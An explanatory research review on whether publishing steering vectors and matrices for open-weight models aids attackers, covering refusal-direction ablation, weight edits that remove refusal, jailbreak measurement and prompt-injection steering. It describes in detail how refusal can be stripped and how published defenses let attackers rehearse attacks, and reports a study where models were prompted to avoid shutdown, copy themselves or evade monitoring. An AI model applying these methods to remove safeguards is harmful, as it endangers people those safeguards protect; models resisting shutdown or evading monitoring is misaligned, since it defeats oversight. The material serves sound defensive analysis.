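# Published steering matrices as an attack surface for open-weight models

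## What are steering vectors and steering matrices?

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change how it behaves. A steering matrix is a grid of numbers used to calculate what to add, based on the model's current state. Both can serve as safety measures, because the right addition makes a model refuse a dangerous request it would otherwise have answered, without retraining.

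Much of this work happens on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and edit. Researchers who build a steering defense for such a model often publish it, and their readers may include people who want to remove the defense. Whether publication helps those people depends on what the published files contain.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and 2,880 numbers in each activation, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Bigger models have more of both. The largest Llama and Qwen models among the 18 in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer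 Residual Streams* (2026) have 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Each layer does this twice, once with an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and once with a small network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. If *x* is the activation at the start of a layer, then (leaving the earlier tokens out of the notation)

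$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

Steering works because of this additive design. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector that a person adds from outside, so one edit at a middle layer reaches every layer above it without changing the weights.

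### Why a behavior can correspond to a direction

An activation with 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. The idea that directions carry meaning is older than today's models. In early systems that represented each word as a vector, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a result close to "queen", an example that *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses to introduce the topic. The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to language models, and to concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness or refusal. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes the hypothesis as a sum:

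$$v = \sum_i \beta_i(v)\, d_i$$

Here *v* is an activation, each *d* is the direction for one concept, and each β is the amount of that concept in *v*. Steering means intervening to change one of the β values.

Ideally, steering one concept would leave the values of the others unchanged. But a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, and the usual explanation for how it does this, the superposition hypothesis, is that the concepts' directions overlap. If they do, pushing an activation along one direction also moves it slightly along others, which is one reason to expect side effects from steering.

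Researchers disagree about how literally to take the linear picture, but a steering defense needs only a modest version of it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) relies on the weaker claim that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work reliably. An experimenter can test that claim on a given model by changing its activations and observing its behavior.

### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

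The standard way to find a direction is to subtract a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average activations on another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for chat models with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The resulting vector, $r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$, is called the difference-in-means vector. They computed one at every layer and at several token positions, then used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the vector that controlled refusal best while disturbing the model least. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups is a natural candidate for a refusal direction, and their experiments on 13 models supported that interpretation.

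The procedure involves no training, and researchers still use it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took the average activation of models in their ordinary role as an assistant and subtracted the average activation of the same models playing other characters. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page or email with cases where it resisted.

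Suppose each activation had just two numbers, and the average activation was (1, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (0, 3). Dividing by its length, 3, gives the unit direction (0, 1). The first coordinate is zero because it has the same average in both groups.

Now take a new request whose activation is (2, 5). Adding the difference gives (2, 8), which has more of whatever separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model should be more inclined to refuse. Removing the direction takes two steps. Multiply the activation and the unit direction coordinate by coordinate and sum the results: 2 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. That is how much of the direction the activation contains. Then subtract five lots of (0, 1), which leaves (2, 0). In general, with $\hat{r}$ for the unit direction,

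$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

Researchers call this projecting out the direction, or ablation. It removes more than undoing an addition would, because it also sets to zero the 1 that the average harmless request had in the second coordinate.

Deployed defenses elaborate on these operations. Russinovich subtracts a fixed amount of the direction and then rescales the result to its original length. In the example, taking three units of (0, 1) away from (2, 5) gives (2, 2), and rescaling gives about (3.8, 3.8). The edit turns the vector without shrinking it, at the price of raising the first coordinate too. Lu and colleagues intervene only when an activation leaves its normal range along the chosen direction, and then clamp it to the edge of that range. With a ceiling of 4, (2, 5) would become (2, 4), while (1, 1) would stay where it was. Anthropic, the AI company where some of that team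 work, reports that the clamp cut harmful responses by roughly half on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, with no loss on capability tests. (A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its safeguards, usually with a specially written prompt.)

A difference in means does not always make a good steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects both groups of activations onto the line through their averages. In some cases the groups overlap heavily along that line, even though a different linear test separates them fairly well, and steering is unreliable in those cases. The effect of steering also depends on its strength. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, behavior changes roughly in proportion to strength when the strength is small, with diminishing returns as it increases.

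### What a matrix adds

A fixed vector shifts every input in the same way. Adding (0, 3) to the average harmless request, (1, 1), gives (1, 4), the average harmful request. The model may then refuse a harmless question, such as one about yoga. In *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this over-refusal as the weakness of steering with vectors.

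A matrix can make the push depend on the input. The rule becomes $x' = x + Mx$, where *M* is the steering matrix. For the two-dimensional example, take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix subtracts the first coordinate from the second and pushes the activation by that amount along (0, 1). For the activation (2, 5), the push is 5 − 2 = 3, so the result is (2, 8), the same as with the fixed vector. For the average harmless request, the push is 1 − 1 = 0, so (1, 1) is unchanged.

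The rank of a steering matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can push an activation. The matrix above has rank one because all its outputs lie along (0, 1). The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs it maps to zero, which for the matrix above is every point whose two coordinates are equal. The rank and the dimension of the null space always add up to the number of input dimensions, so in a stream of 2,880 dimensions, a matrix of rank 100 has a null space of 2,780 dimensions. Ablation amounts to using a steering matrix of rank one, $-\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}$, whose null space contains every activation with no component along $\hat{r}$.

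Some defenses, such as AlphaSteer, choose the matrix so that harmless activations lie in or near its null space. The fit is always approximate because activations vary between real requests. A harmless request at (1, 1.5), for example, would still get a push of 0.5 from the matrix above. A full steering matrix also contains far more numbers than a steering vector, about 8.3 million compared with 2,880 for gpt-oss-20b. The matrix's numbers are all computed from examples of what the defender counts as harmful and harmless.

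### Open weights and white-box access

OpenAI says its smaller open-weight model can run with 16 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary laptop could run it. Anyone who downloads the model can change its weights by further training. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that after release it could not add new safeguards or withdraw access. Anyone running a private copy also controls what other code runs alongside it, including any steering code.

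In security research, a white-box attacker is someone who can read a model's weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how a result would change if a number it depends on changed slightly, so it shows the attacker which changes to try. An attacker can have this knowledge without controlling the system under attack. Russinovich considers an attacker who knows the model, the defense and the exact vector, but can only reach the system through text that someone else's AI agent will later retrieve.

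### How researchers judge an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have reached the attack's goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that this rate depends on the judge, which may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Arditi and colleagues used two automatic judges. One searched for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Since a reply can avoid those phrases and still be gibberish, they also used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to check whether each reply was harmful.

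The choice of judge can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored the responses using a published guide. The researchers read the final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. Trained classifiers can also mislead. One detected no successes for an attack that wraps the request in a nested science-fiction story, while the language-model judge gave that attack a success rate of 37.3%.

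The number of tries matters about as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$. At *p* = 1%, this is about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 harmful requests without any attack. With one try per request, none succeeded under either the phrase search or the language-model judge. With 100 tries per request, 100% succeeded at least once under the phrase search and 50% under the language-model judge.

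A success rate of 65% for one attack and 40% for another does not by itself show which is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable when they estimate the same thing and each does so accurately. Success also needs a careful definition. For an attack that plants instructions in an email, Russinovich uses a loose definition, which requires the model to perform the planted action, and a strict one, which requires it to deliver the attacker's exact text. He also rejects any defense that achieves a low rate because the model has stopped acting altogether.

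### What a defense's authors can publish

"Publishing a defense" can mean releasing any of the following, alone or together.

- The method, meaning an account of how to compute the vector or matrix and where in the model to apply it. A research paper normally gives at least this much.
- The code that carries the method out. Arditi and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both released theirs.
- The fitting data, which are the example prompts, with their labels, from which the authors computed the averages or fitted the matrix. Russinovich releases a collection of examples from which his program always draws the same fitting samples.
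- Thresholds and other settings, such as the layers involved, the strength of the push, or the limit beyond which a clamp takes effect.
- The vector or matrix itself, as a file of numbers. The fitted directions for *CounterSteer* come with its release.
- A defended checkpoint, meaning a full copy of the model's weights with the defense built in, as opposed to the original checkpoint from before. Gray Swan AI's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-RR* is one, and the company has released *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR* as well. Both contain circuit breakers, the product of training that pushes activations off their usual course when they lead toward harmful output. There is no separate steering file to load or leave out, because the defense is in the weights.

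## Who is the attacker, and what does publication add to what they already have?

How much a published steering matrix helps an attacker depends on what they already control. It is of little use to someone who can leave the steering switched off, but it may be much more useful to someone who can only send messages to the chatbot they are attacking.

### Four positions and three aims

In the simplest case, the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, starting from the original checkpoint. They can load or ignore any steering defense published for that model.

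Other attackers face a hosted service, where a company runs the same public model on its own servers with the published defense switched on. These attackers can study the model and the defense on their own computers, but they can send only text to the company's copy. They may type that text themselves as customers, or plant it in a web page that someone's AI agent will later read.

A third group can download only the defended checkpoint. They can run it and edit it freely, but the developer has not released the weights from before the defense.

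Finally, some people distribute steering files for others to load. A malicious distributor does not need to defeat a defense on their own machine, because the damage happens on the machines of people who trust the file.

Attackers in these positions can have three aims. The first is to undo the defense and restore the behavior the model had without it. The second is to ablate the feature the defense relies on. A matrix that pushes activations toward refusal works only if later layers turn that push into a refusal, so an attacker could leave the matrix running and remove the refusal direction downstream. The third is to find inputs on which the defense does not act. The two-dimensional matrix in the previous section does not push an activation whose coordinates are equal, so it would not change the activation of a harmful request worded to land at (4, 4).

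| Position | Undo the defense | Ablate the feature it relies on | Find inputs on which it does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs their own copy | Nothing for run-time steering, which they can leave off | Perhaps a shortcut to a direction they could estimate themselves | Little, since they can turn the defense off |
| Faces a hosted service | Nothing, since they cannot reach the operator's machines | Nothing, for the same reason | A replica of the defended model to practice on |
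| Has only the defended checkpoint | An account of which weights the developer changed and how | A warning about which measurements the defense distorts | A guide to where the defense is weak; the checkpoint itself already supplies gradients |
| Distributes steering files | A trusted file to imitate or weaken | A direction they can reverse and pass on | A file they can alter so that it ignores chosen inputs |

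### Secrecy protects nothing on a private copy

Run-time steering has a strength setting. With λ for the strength, the rule for a steering matrix becomes

$$x' = x + \lambda Mx.$$

In *AlphaSteer* (2025), the defense stopped more jailbreaks as the steering strength λ increased. The person running the model sets λ, and setting it to zero gives $x' = x$, which is the original model. They can do this without ever seeing the matrix *M*, so keeping *M* secret would only prevent them from using the defense.

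Run-time steering is therefore a defense for operators who want it switched on, such as a company protecting its customers or someone who wants their own assistant to ignore instructions hidden in emails. Security researchers have long accepted that a defense is meaningful only if the attacker is limited in some way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses for machine-learning models, gives the example of an unconstrained attacker who flips bits in the network's weights. Someone with a private copy of the model has roughly that much control over it.

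Most chat models already refuse many harmful requests before anyone adds steering. A published steering matrix built around refusal might still help this person by showing where in the model that ability sits. But Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions without any defender's files. Attackers may not even need to find them, because *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight models with their refusals already removed are publicly available.

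### Why a hosted service is different

If a company runs an email assistant on a public model, with a published steering vector that makes it less likely to obey instructions hidden in messages, an attacker can turn the vector off in their own copy, but that copy can't read anyone else's mail. Russinovich makes this point about *CounterSteer*, noting that knowing the exact vector doesn't give an attacker access to the agent's tools, credentials or servers.

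With the published vector, an attacker can rebuild the defended model privately, use its gradients to search for a text that works, and send only the finished text to the live service. Without the vector, they have to test their texts on the live service, where the operator may limit the number of attempts or notice a pattern. Publication could therefore matter for attacks on the live service, though it cannot for attacks on the private copy, and how much it matters needs to be measured.

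The operator can also change the steering strength, fit another vector, add an output filter or close an account. A developer gives up these options by releasing weights.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the search for a key

The rule people usually invoke here comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire*, Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883) set out six requirements for a cipher an army could use over a long period. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

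Kerckhoffs said that the material part of a system, the "tables, dictionaries or mechanical devices" that people need in order to apply it, must not need to stay secret. He explicitly excluded the key. He reasoned that if a system depends on secrecy and many people hold a copy, any engagement that one of them takes part in could expose it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else should count as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version was "the enemy knows the system".

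By this standard, a steering matrix looks much more like one of Kerckhoffs's tables than like a key, because every server that applies the defense needs a copy of it.

An operator might still want to treat the steering matrix as a secret key. Carlini and colleagues say a machine-learning defense may reasonably rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to a network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

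A steering vector acts in the middle of the network, so that particular subtraction does not work on it. But an attacker can often recompute the vector. Anyone with the public weights and the published method can fit their own direction, and a good method should give them something close to the defender's. Russinovich ranks candidate directions partly by whether separate batches of examples produce similar ones, using a cosine similarity of 0.70 as the reference point (1 would mean identical directions). This is a sensible test of whether a direction reflects something real in the model, but a direction that others can reproduce makes a poor key, because a key should be one arbitrary choice among a great many. For the same reason, a replacement for a leaked vector will probably resemble the old one if it is fitted to the same behavior in the same model.

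For a hosted service, the nearest thing to a key is control of the servers, which the operator protects with ordinary passwords and other credentials that it can change. A public model on a private machine has no equivalent unless someone designs one in, which researchers have tried to do. *SpanKey* (2026) uses a secret matrix injected into the network and assumes that the weights may leak. It offers no cryptographic guarantee, and it discusses feasible ways that someone who has the weights but doesn't know the matrix could bypass the scheme. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the owner alters a small set of sensitive weights until the model is useless. The key lists those weights' positions and original values, and writing those values back restores the model.

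*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine public weights with a secret. It describes a tiered language model whose secret key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the parameters by swapping attention heads and MLP neurons between layers. The public model runs as an ordinary language model, and rearranging it with the key gives it an extra ability. The team trained a model with 180 million parameters to recall 400 invented biographies only when rearranged. It recalled all of them in that form and none in its public form. An attacker who fine-tuned the public form on half of the biographies still recovered none of the others. Accuracy also stayed near zero for attackers who held up to 90% of the key.

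These results are encouraging, but the larger of the two models that El Feghali and colleagues trained has only 650 million parameters. They offer no proof of security, and they name several stronger attacks that they did not try, including a structured search for the right rearrangement. Developers would also have to train such a model from scratch, because rearranging an existing one destroys it. The key also does badly on the replaceability test, because if one authorized user leaked it, everyone who had downloaded the weights could use it, and replacing it would require training a new model.

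A more basic mismatch is that a steering defense leaves nothing for a key to withhold. A tiered model keeps the restricted ability out of reach until someone supplies the key, whereas a steering defense leaves the ability in the public weights and adds steering that discourages its use. The attacker wants the published model without that steering.

### When a defense depends on a secret original

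A defense built into the weights, such as circuit breakers, protects only against an attacker who doesn't have the original checkpoint. An attacker who has it can run it instead, or subtract its weights from the defended ones to see exactly what the defender changed.

Some designs therefore assume that attackers never get the original model. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) defends against abliteration, the removal of refusals by ablation, by replacing the model's refusal signal with random stand-ins that are harder to find. Truong intends the method for developers who have not yet released their model, and says that access to the unprotected original defeats its purpose. Muhamed and colleagues make the same assumption for their defense, which plants decoy directions to mislead anyone searching for the refusal direction. Citing Kerckhoffs, they assume an attacker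 who knows about the defense and adapts to it, but who has no copy of the earlier weights and does no fine-tuning.

The second restriction also matters, because hiding the original checkpoint does not stop attackers from training the refusals away. Muhamed and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that most tampering uses automated tools that need no training. If so, a defense against those tools would still stop many attackers, though probably not the most determined.

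The original checkpoint serves the same purpose here as the key in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, because restoring the old values removes the restriction. But a developer can keep the checkpoint secret only until the first release.

The assumption can hold for a new model if its developer adds the defense before anyone outside has the weights and never leaks or publishes the earlier version. It fails for almost any model that is already public. Truong tested on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and Muhamed and colleagues tested on six model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Anyone can download the originals of these. Using public models is reasonable, since few researchers have an unreleased one to work with, and the results show how the defenses might perform if the originals were secret. But a hardened copy of Llama 3 would not keep anyone from using the ordinary one.

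Muhamed and colleagues also suggest that hosting platforms and downstream distributors could harden checkpoints. The assumption will rarely hold for these groups, because they usually start from weights that someone else has released.

Even if a developer does everything in the right order, an attacker may still have an alternative. The Qwen3 models, for example, come in a "Base" version without instruction training as well as in versions trained to follow instructions. An attacker willing to fine-tune could start from a base model and never train refusals into it. They could also pick a different undefended model that is good enough for their purpose. Withholding the original therefore helps most when the new model can do something harmful that no public model can.

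### Is a model that is easy to steer also easy to attack?

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) calls a model steerable if interventions reliably change its behavior. He separates authorized steerability, which lets builders get the behavior they intend, from unauthorized steerability, which lets attackers get behavior the builders disallow. Safety requires high authorized steerability, because people need to be able to make a model stop or refuse, while security requires low unauthorized steerability. But when the weights are public, builders and attackers can use the same techniques, so he expects that a model that responds well to its builders will often respond well to attackers too.

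His experiment used 76 scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. He ended each prompt with a short instruction that either encouraged or forbade such behavior, and had another language model judge the answers. The added text moved the instruction-trained version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model much further in both directions than the base version. The instruction-trained version showed the behavior in 81.69% of cases with the encouraging text and 2.82% with the forbidding text, compared with 60.00% and 25.35% for the base version.

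This shows that the model follows instructions from whoever writes the end of the prompt. It cannot show that builders and attackers must have equal influence, because the experiment gave the model no information that distinguished them. Activation steering can also help either side. Russinovich reduced the success rate of planted instructions by subtracting a direction, and on Llama-3.1-8B he raised it from 13.5% to 55.8% by adding the direction. But to add it, an attacker has to control the code that runs the model or persuade the person who does to load a malicious file.

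Hosted services can give builders and attackers different amounts of influence. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source, with the system message at the top, then the developer's, the user's, and text returned by tools. The trained model followed its operator more closely and was harder for others to manipulate, the opposite of what we would expect if Hoscilowicz's argument held everywhere. When the system message included a safety policy, training reduced the rate of unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7%. The researchers also paid 127 people to try to make the model break higher-ranking instructions, with a bounty for success. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 on average, up from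 33).

The separation is far from complete. When Guo and colleagues trained a second model to attack the improved one, the second model's success rate rose as training went on. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the boundary between system and user instructions as brittle, and gives examples in which a user's request outweighs the system message inside the model. Still, the gap between authorized and unauthorized steerability evidently can grow, and it grew here because the service decides which text gets the "system" label. Someone running a private copy writes the system message themselves, so their instructions rank highest.

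The two kinds of steerability are still partly linked when a model is hosted, because the operator can weaken the model by accident. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who could neither see nor change a steering vector that the operator had added for an innocent reason, such as reducing needless refusals. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a vector added for that purpose cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but it also raised the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. That vector was a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so some damage was predictable. More surprisingly, a vector meant only to encourage answers in JSON, a standard data format, raised the success rate of harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%.

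The likely cause is overlap between directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also traces changes in jailbreak success to interference with refusal, and finds that removing the refusal component from a steering vector partly reverses the damage. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues reduced the problem by including harmful prompts among the examples used to fit the vector. A file shared in good faith to improve formatting could make every model that loads it easier to jailbreak, even if no attacker has touched it.

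A model that resisted tampering with its activations would help even when the attacker has a private copy. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a weak form of this resistance in Llama-3.3-70B. When they steered the model toward irrelevant topics, it broke off, started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of responses. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised this to 14.8%. But they point out that the model cannot distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering, so stronger resistance might also block defenses that use steering. Training models to detect steering has not made them resist it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the trained models became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points on a set of factual questions.

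## Can refusal be removed without the defender's files?

Someone who holds the weights can remove refusal from most of the open-weight chat models that researchers have tested, without any file from the people who built a steering defense. They can estimate a refusal direction from a few hundred ordinary prompts and then remove it. Arditi and colleagues showed this in 2024. Researchers have since argued about why it works and whether it works as well on recent models.

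### Adding the direction and taking it away

The 2024 study tested 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, a difference-in-means direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. But a direction can separate the two kinds of request without affecting refusal, so the researchers ran two causal tests.

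In the first, they ablated the direction at every layer and token while the models answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and ablation sharply reduced refusals. For Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the safety classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

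In the second test, the researchers instead added the direction at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. If removing the direction stops refusals and adding it causes them, it is probably part of how the model refuses.

Arditi and colleagues picked each direction from many candidates by running smaller versions of the same tests, so some success was to be expected, although the final tests used new prompts. They describe the work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find such directions, and they say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

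They also looked at four base models, which have not yet had chat or safety training. Harmful prompts already moved these models' activations along the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. Safety training seems to build on something the model had already learned. If so, a defender who fits a refusal vector is measuring a feature of the public model that other people can also measure.

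### Why an edit to the weights does the same thing

Ablation at run time needs extra code that changes activations as the model works. Changing the weights once has the same effect. Each attention or MLP step writes to the residual stream through a final matrix, $W$. If $t$ is the input to that matrix, the stream goes from $x$ to $x + Wt$. Ablating the unit direction $\hat{r}$ afterwards gives

$$(x + Wt) - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}(x + Wt) = (x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x) + (W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W)\,t.$$

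Suppose the direction is already missing from everything in the stream so far. Then $\hat{r}^{\top}x = 0$, the first bracket is just $x$, and the result is what the model would compute without any intervention if its matrix were

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W.$$

The new matrix's output has no component along $\hat{r}$. For the argument to hold from the first layer on, the edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the token embedding matrix, and any bias terms.

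Suppose that, in two dimensions, the refusal direction is (0, 1), the stream is at (2, 0), and the next component would add (1, 3). With run-time ablation, the component adds (1, 3), giving (3, 3), and resetting the second coordinate to zero then leaves (3, 0). With edited weights, the component adds (1, 0) instead, which also gives (3, 0). The edited model is an ordinary set of weights, so people can copy and share it without steering code.

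The equivalence does not hold in every architecture. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that some Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output after the final matrix and before adding it to the stream. Each coordinate has its own scale factor, so the rescaling can restore part of the removed direction. Suppose $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and an edited component writes (4, −3). The projection of this output onto $\hat{r}$ is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. If the model then doubles the second coordinate, the output becomes (4, −6) and its projection becomes −2.4. Ablation at run time avoids the problem when it acts on the stream after the rescaling.

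### What the edit costs

Arditi and colleagues compared their weight edit with other jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The attack success rate was 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, it was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, and 79.9% without it. The gap was similar for Llama-2 70B, at 4.4% and 62.9%. Anyone running a private copy can omit the system prompt, so the higher figures better represent that situation. But the lower figures show that the edited Llama 2 models could still refuse when the system prompt encouraged it.

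The edited models kept most of their other abilities. Across general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average loss was under one percentage point, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for a cover-up.

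Reducing refusals does not necessarily make a model more capable. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) removed one direction from small open-weight models. The average score on legitimate security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the rate of compliance with harmful requests outside those tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

### What a published refusal vector would add

Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. Unlike fine-tuning, their method needs no examples of harmful answers. They judged that it would not substantially change the risks of releasing weights.

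Similar reasoning applies to a defender's refusal vector. Choosing a direction took about an hour for the largest models in the study, so a published vector saves its reader roughly that much computing and the trouble of collecting prompts. That saving should matter little to anyone who already knows how to apply a vector.

One way this inference could fail is that estimation sometimes goes wrong. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate difference-in-means directions had side effects too large for a successful attack. In Young's study, one such edit to Gemma-4-31B did not reduce refusal. The model refused 89.3% of harmful prompts before the edit and 90.1% after. Young also cites Petrov, who matched the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic and got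 no working refusal direction. In cases like these, a vector already tested by someone else could save real effort. It would not be the only option, though, since other edits in Young's study did lower refusal in Gemma-4-31B.

A developer can also interfere with the estimate before release, by training the model so that it keeps refusing after the direction is removed or so that a search for the direction gives a misleading result. A steering matrix is much larger than a vector, so it may reveal information that a difference in means does not.

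Finally, the inference assumes that refusal is simple enough for a rough estimate to capture, and researchers disagree about that.

### One direction, several, or a cone?

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to search for refusal directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behavior on harmless ones. The resulting vectors worked about as well as the difference-in-means direction when ablated, and better on average when subtracted. Ablating them also did less damage to the model. On TruthfulQA, the original Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1, compared with 52.8 after ablation of the difference-in-means direction and 56.7 after ablation of the new one.

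The team then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they describe as cones:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

Here the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to one another, and the cone contains every weighted sum of them with no negative weights. With two directions the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it resembles the corner of a room. The researchers report that cones of several dimensions exist in which every direction controls refusal. If only one direction controlled refusal, the cone would be a single ray from the origin.

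They add that two directions at right angles may still interact, because later layers are nonlinear and ablating one direction can change how much of the other appears there. They therefore require that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected across layers, and they report several refusal directions that pass this stricter test.

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) supports the idea that refusal takes up more than one dimension. It takes several related directions from the cluster of harmful activations. On one model, ablating several of them gave an attack success rate of 91.82%, compared with 74.84% for one direction.

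*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence. The researchers computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, replies to questions too incomplete to answer, and replies to requests that treat the model as human. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. On Gemma 2 9B, each one pushed refusals to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones. Rates that close to 100% have little room to differ, but the researchers saw the same trade-off at lower strengths. The style of refusal did change, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing short expressions of confusion.

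The directions differed more under ablation. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, ablating a direction computed from one category of prompts turned between 0% and 73.5% of refusals in a mixed test set into non-refusals. Ablating a single direction computed from all 11 categories worked much better, converting 87.1% of refusals for Qwen, 69.5% for Llama 3 and 81.1% for Gemma 2. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to one subject or style.

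Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions, since refusal can have a complicated representation and still be simple to turn off. Young makes this point when reviewing the debate, and cites work by Pan and colleagues in which one dominant direction in Llama-3-8B controlled refusal while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, modified it.

The existence of a cone does not strengthen the case for keeping a refusal vector secret. If many directions control refusal, an attacker has more chances of finding one that works and less need for the defender's. If removing refusal completely takes several directions, a single published vector gives the attacker only part of what they need.

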